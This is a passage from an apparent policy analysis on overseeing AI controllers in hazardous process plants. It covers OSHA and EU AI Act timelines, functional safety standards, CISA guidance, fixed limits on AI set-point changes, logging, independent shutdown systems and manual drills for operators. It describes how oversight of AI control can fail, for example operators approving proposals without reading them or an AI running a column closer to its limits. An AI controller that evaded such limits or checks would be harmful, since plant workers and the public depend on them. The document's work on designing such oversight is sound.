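| OSHA process safety rule | Proposal, July 1990 | In force, May 1992 | 1 year 10 months |
| The same rule, in full use | Proposal, July 1990 | All first hazard analyses due, May 1997 | 6 years 10 months |
| IEC 61508, first edition | Draft, 1993 | Publication, December 1998 | 5 to 6 years |
| EU AI Act, duties for critical infrastructure | Act in force, August 2024 | Duties apply, December 2027 | 3 years 4 months |
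| EU AI Act, duties for AI in regulated products | Act in force, August 2024 | Duties apply, August 2028 | 4 years |

The European figures leave out the years of drafting before the Act became law. The lead time should also include staffing. When the EU postponed these duties, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave two reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

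### Why half of plants is too late

In the middle case, AI control never reaches half of all plants, because so few small plants are ready that adoption levels off at about a third. A regulator that waited for the halfway point in order to have more experience to draw on would therefore wait forever. Even among large plants, half won't have AI control until about 2042.

A count of plants also doesn't show where the danger is if the largest sites adopt first and hold most of the hazardous material, as in the earlier example.

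Plants that buy from the same supplier may also run the same model. Suppose 100 plants do, and the model mishandles a fault that occurs at each plant about once every five years. The group as a whole then has the fault 20 times a year, or about every 18 days. If the first plant reports the accident and the supplier corrects the model within a month, one or two other plants will probably have the same fault in the meantime. If nobody reports it, 20 plants could have the same accident in a year without knowing about the others.

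An update could be worse, because a supplier that sends it to all 100 plants on the same day could introduce the same new flaw at every plant before any of them has operated with the update. Suppliers can avoid this by updating a few low-hazard plants first.

Operators also begin to lose practice as soon as the AI takes over, whatever the rest of the industry is doing. Before the AI took over two valves at Yokkaichi, operators adjusted them almost 100 times a day. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information if the AI misses it. CISA gives no measurements of how fast skills decline, and nobody appears to have published any for AI-controlled plants.

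If a tenth of a plant's operators leave each year, 41 percent of those on shift five years after the AI takes over will have joined since it did (1 − 0.9^5). They may never have run the column by hand, yet a rule that relies on operators to take over from the AI would depend on them. Manual drills therefore need to start with the first closed-loop installation.

### What existing rules require of an AI controller

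In the United States, the 1992 rule already covers AI controllers at hazardous plants, although it doesn't mention AI. The current text, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the government's online eCFR, applies to processes with listed chemicals above set quantities and to most processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, which includes most refinery units.

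Before changing the technology or procedures of such a process, the employer must follow a written procedure called management of change. For an AI controller, the employer must record why the change is technically sound, how it affects safety and health, how operating procedures will differ, how long the change will last and who must authorize it. Operators need training before the changed process starts up. If the change alters the plant's recorded safety information, such as its safe temperature limits, the employer must carry out a safety review before start-up. A team must update the hazard analysis at least every five years.

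The Environmental Protection Agency has a matching requirement, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces. Cutting staff because the AI has taken over their work could require a separate review. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when personnel changes require one.

The American rule is weaker on changes after installation. It exempts a "replacement in kind" from review, meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A pump with the same specification behaves much like the old one, but a retrained AI model can satisfy the same specification and make different control decisions. If the specification lists only the model's inputs, outputs and limits, a plant could install a new version every month without a review. Naming the model version in the specification would make each new version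 subject to review.

Operating without continuous supervision raises a harder problem. The rule requires employers to assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators. A plant could perhaps comply with an operator on call, but an operator who is 40 minutes away can't respond in time to a fault that develops in ten minutes.

IEC 61508 applies to electrical and computer systems that perform safety functions in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. These functional safety standards cover an interlock that stops the feed when pressure gets too high, but they normally don't cover an AI that adjusts reflux to save steam, because the AI doesn't perform a safety function.

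A company that wanted to put AI inside the interlock would find little help in the functional safety standards. According to *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, IEC 61508 has no usable guidance on AI, and the third edition, then being drafted, was not due to add any. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects that edition in early 2027. Plans may have changed since KAN wrote, but if the third edition leaves out AI, the next edition could be many years away. The second, which replaced the first in 2010, will have lasted almost 17 years.

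Some of the missing guidance exists elsewhere. In January 2024, a joint committee of two international standards bodies published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers AI used inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. Most plants would use the last of these arrangements. Nemko Digital, a certification company, notes that the report sets no mandatory requirements and that a technical specification, TS 22440, is to follow. Building on this work could save rule-makers two or three years.

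The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review reports that these duties now start on December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028.

Many process controllers may never come under the EU AI Act's oversight requirements. The Act's entry on critical infrastructure lists the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, along with road traffic and digital infrastructure, but not chemical production or oil refining. Even at a power station, the entry covers only AI that serves as a safety component. Under the 2026 amendment, an AI meant solely for automation or for optimizing performance has no safety function, and most suppliers' products for process control fit that description.

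A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's reading of European Commission guidance, says this can include systems that seem unrelated to safety. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reads the draft guidance more narrowly for critical infrastructure, saying the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. The Commission says it may update its examples, so suppliers can't yet be sure which reading will prevail.

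Suppliers also have a reason to launch early. If one unit of a high-risk system is lawfully on the EU market before the duties start, the supplier can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Retraining a controller for each new column might or might not count as such a change. If it doesn't, a supplier could still be selling a 2027 model to new plants in 2035 without meeting the duties.

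The European Union regulates machinery separately under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), whose safety requirements could affect AI that suppliers build into equipment such as compressors. The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime and required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have two months to object to the Commission's text, according to the procedure reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. An objection could leave little time before the deadline.

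CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on December 3, 2025, that fits AI control in plants better than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. They ask owners to keep an inventory of AI components and to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to control without AI. They also advise owners to write contracts that require suppliers to disclose signs that an AI can take inappropriate action and that let the operator disable AI features. CISA notes that most current AI standards are for office and business computing.

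### Checks for each authority level

A plant needs stronger checks as its AI gains authority. The following set combines CISA's advice and ordinary plant practice with some additions:

| Authority level | Checks to have in place first | Sign that they are failing |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | A log of each recommendation and the operator's response | Operators follow advice that a second sensor contradicts |
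| Acts after approval | Fixed limits on proposals, and test proposals that are deliberately wrong | Operators approve the wrong ones |
| Acts under supervision | Limits on the size and speed of moves, an independent shutdown system, manual drills, and a tested return to ordinary control | More shutdowns, or slow takeovers |
| Acts without continuous supervision | All of these, plus a safe state that the plant can reach with nobody present | The AI hands back control and nobody is there to take it |

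To test whether operators check proposals before approving them, a plant could send an operator a few deliberately wrong ones each month and block those proposals from reaching the process. If operators approve half of them, the plant is effectively at the next authority level and needs that level's checks.

Engineers should program fixed limits into the ordinary control system, where the AI can't change them. They can work out the speed limit from how long a person takes to step in:

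fastest allowed change = safe margin / time to notice and take over

In the simulated acetone column, the pressure set point is 1.0 bar and the safety system acts at 1.35 bar. Suppose engineers let the AI raise the set point but want to keep it below 1.2 bar until someone can intervene. If an operator needs 20 minutes, the AI may raise it by at most 0.01 bar a minute (0.2 / 20). If the nearest engineer is two hours away, the limit drops to less than 0.002 bar a minute. These limits ignore the delay between a new set point and the change in pressure, so a real plant would need a wider margin. The set point also needs a fixed ceiling of 1.2 bar in case nobody intervenes.

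An independent shutdown system is the most important check, but having one doesn't make the AI's mistakes harmless. Suppose an interlock fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If it is needed once in ten years, it will fail about once in 10,000 years. If an AI runs the column closer to its limits and triggers the interlock once a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years, even though the interlock itself hasn't changed. Under IEC 61508, engineers choose how reliable a safety system must be, on a scale from 1 to 4, according to how much the plant depends on it. They should reassess that level if shutdowns become more frequent after the AI takes over.

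Logs need to record what the AI received and did, and when. CISA adds that the AI should have its own identity in the log, distinct from that of any person or other machine. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell whether the operator or the AI raised a set point two minutes before a shutdown. The log should also include the model version, because the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

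Manual drills cost little compared with what the AI saves. Suppose five crews each have one operator for a column, and each operator runs it by hand for one 12-hour shift every three months. That takes 240 hours a year, or 3 percent of an 8,000-hour year. If the AI saves $300,000 a year, the drills reduce that by about $9,000. OSHA requires refresher training at least every three years, which is probably too seldom for a skill that operators no longer use at work. Crews can practise handling serious faults only on a simulator, but the return to manual control needs testing on the plant itself.

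In that test, a supervisor switches off the AI without warning during steady operation and times how long the operator takes to get the column under control. The plant should also test what happens when the AI stops responding without reporting a failure, since the ordinary controllers will keep holding the AI's last set points. The operators at ENEOS Materials phoned for permission to stop the AI, which shows why an off switch isn't enough without drills.

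Incident reports should include mistakes that operators caught or fixed limits blocked. The OSHA rule requires an investigation only when an incident caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so. If an AI proposes a dangerous set point and a fixed limit blocks it, the rule usually wouldn't require an investigation, but 100 other plants using the same model would need to know about the mistake.

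### Do early rules freeze poor designs?

Rules written in 2027 would be based on the AI of 2027. For example, if a rule required operators to approve every set-point change, at 200 proposals a shift they would learn to approve without reading. The rule would also exclude a later system that was safer because it could act only within tight limits. In the 1980s, OSHA concluded from special inspections of chemical plants that standards specifying equipment "tend to freeze technology" and might reduce employers' safety efforts.

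The EU's experience also supports the objection. It set a date for the high-risk duties before the technical standards existed, found that this made compliance more burdensome than expected, and had to postpone the duties for critical infrastructure by 16 months. Companies that prepared for the original date may take the next one less seriously.

Waiting to prepare oversight has also worked badly in the past. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes the early use of computers in plant safety systems as "poorly thought out and planned", with inadequate safety requirements and documents that didn't match the equipment. It cites a British analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, which found that 60 percent of the failures were "built in" before the system went into use. Better operators could not have removed those faults, but checks before installation might have found some.

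OSHA's 1992 rule requires plants to manage hazards without telling them which equipment to use, so it can still govern the installation of an AI controller. It has been less reliable at preventing accidents. The Texas City refinery had been subject to the rule for almost 13 years when a tower there overflowed. A flexible rule depends on inspectors who can tell a good hazard analysis from mere paperwork, and probably very few people can do that for AI control.

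Incident reporting and testing can come first because neither prescribes a design. They also take less time to set up. Suppose a reporting system takes one year, a shared set of tests two years and a binding standard five, and work on all of them begins in January 2027:

| Measure | Ready | Fast case (trigger in spring 2029) | Middle case (trigger in mid-2031) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | January 2028 | In time | In time |
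| Shared tests | January 2029 | In time | In time |
| Binding standard | January 2032 | Almost three years late | About half a year late |

This order answers most of the objection, but it doesn't justify delaying the standard. If work on the standard waited for two years of reports, it would begin in January 2030 and finish in January 2035, when, in the middle case, about 19 percent of large plants would have AI acting without prior approval. Drafters can begin now and set the numerical limits once the reports come in.

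Reporting would also have to be compulsory for hazardous plants. The public record of AI control shows that companies announce their successes, but they have little reason to volunteer reports of near misses, such as an AI almost flooding a tower. They would be more willing to report if the regulator removed company names before sharing the details with other plants. If the reports showed that fixed limits caught nearly every mistake, the standard could focus on how to set those limits. If they showed that operators struggled to take over, the standard would need stricter rules on drills and staffing before any plant left its control room empty.
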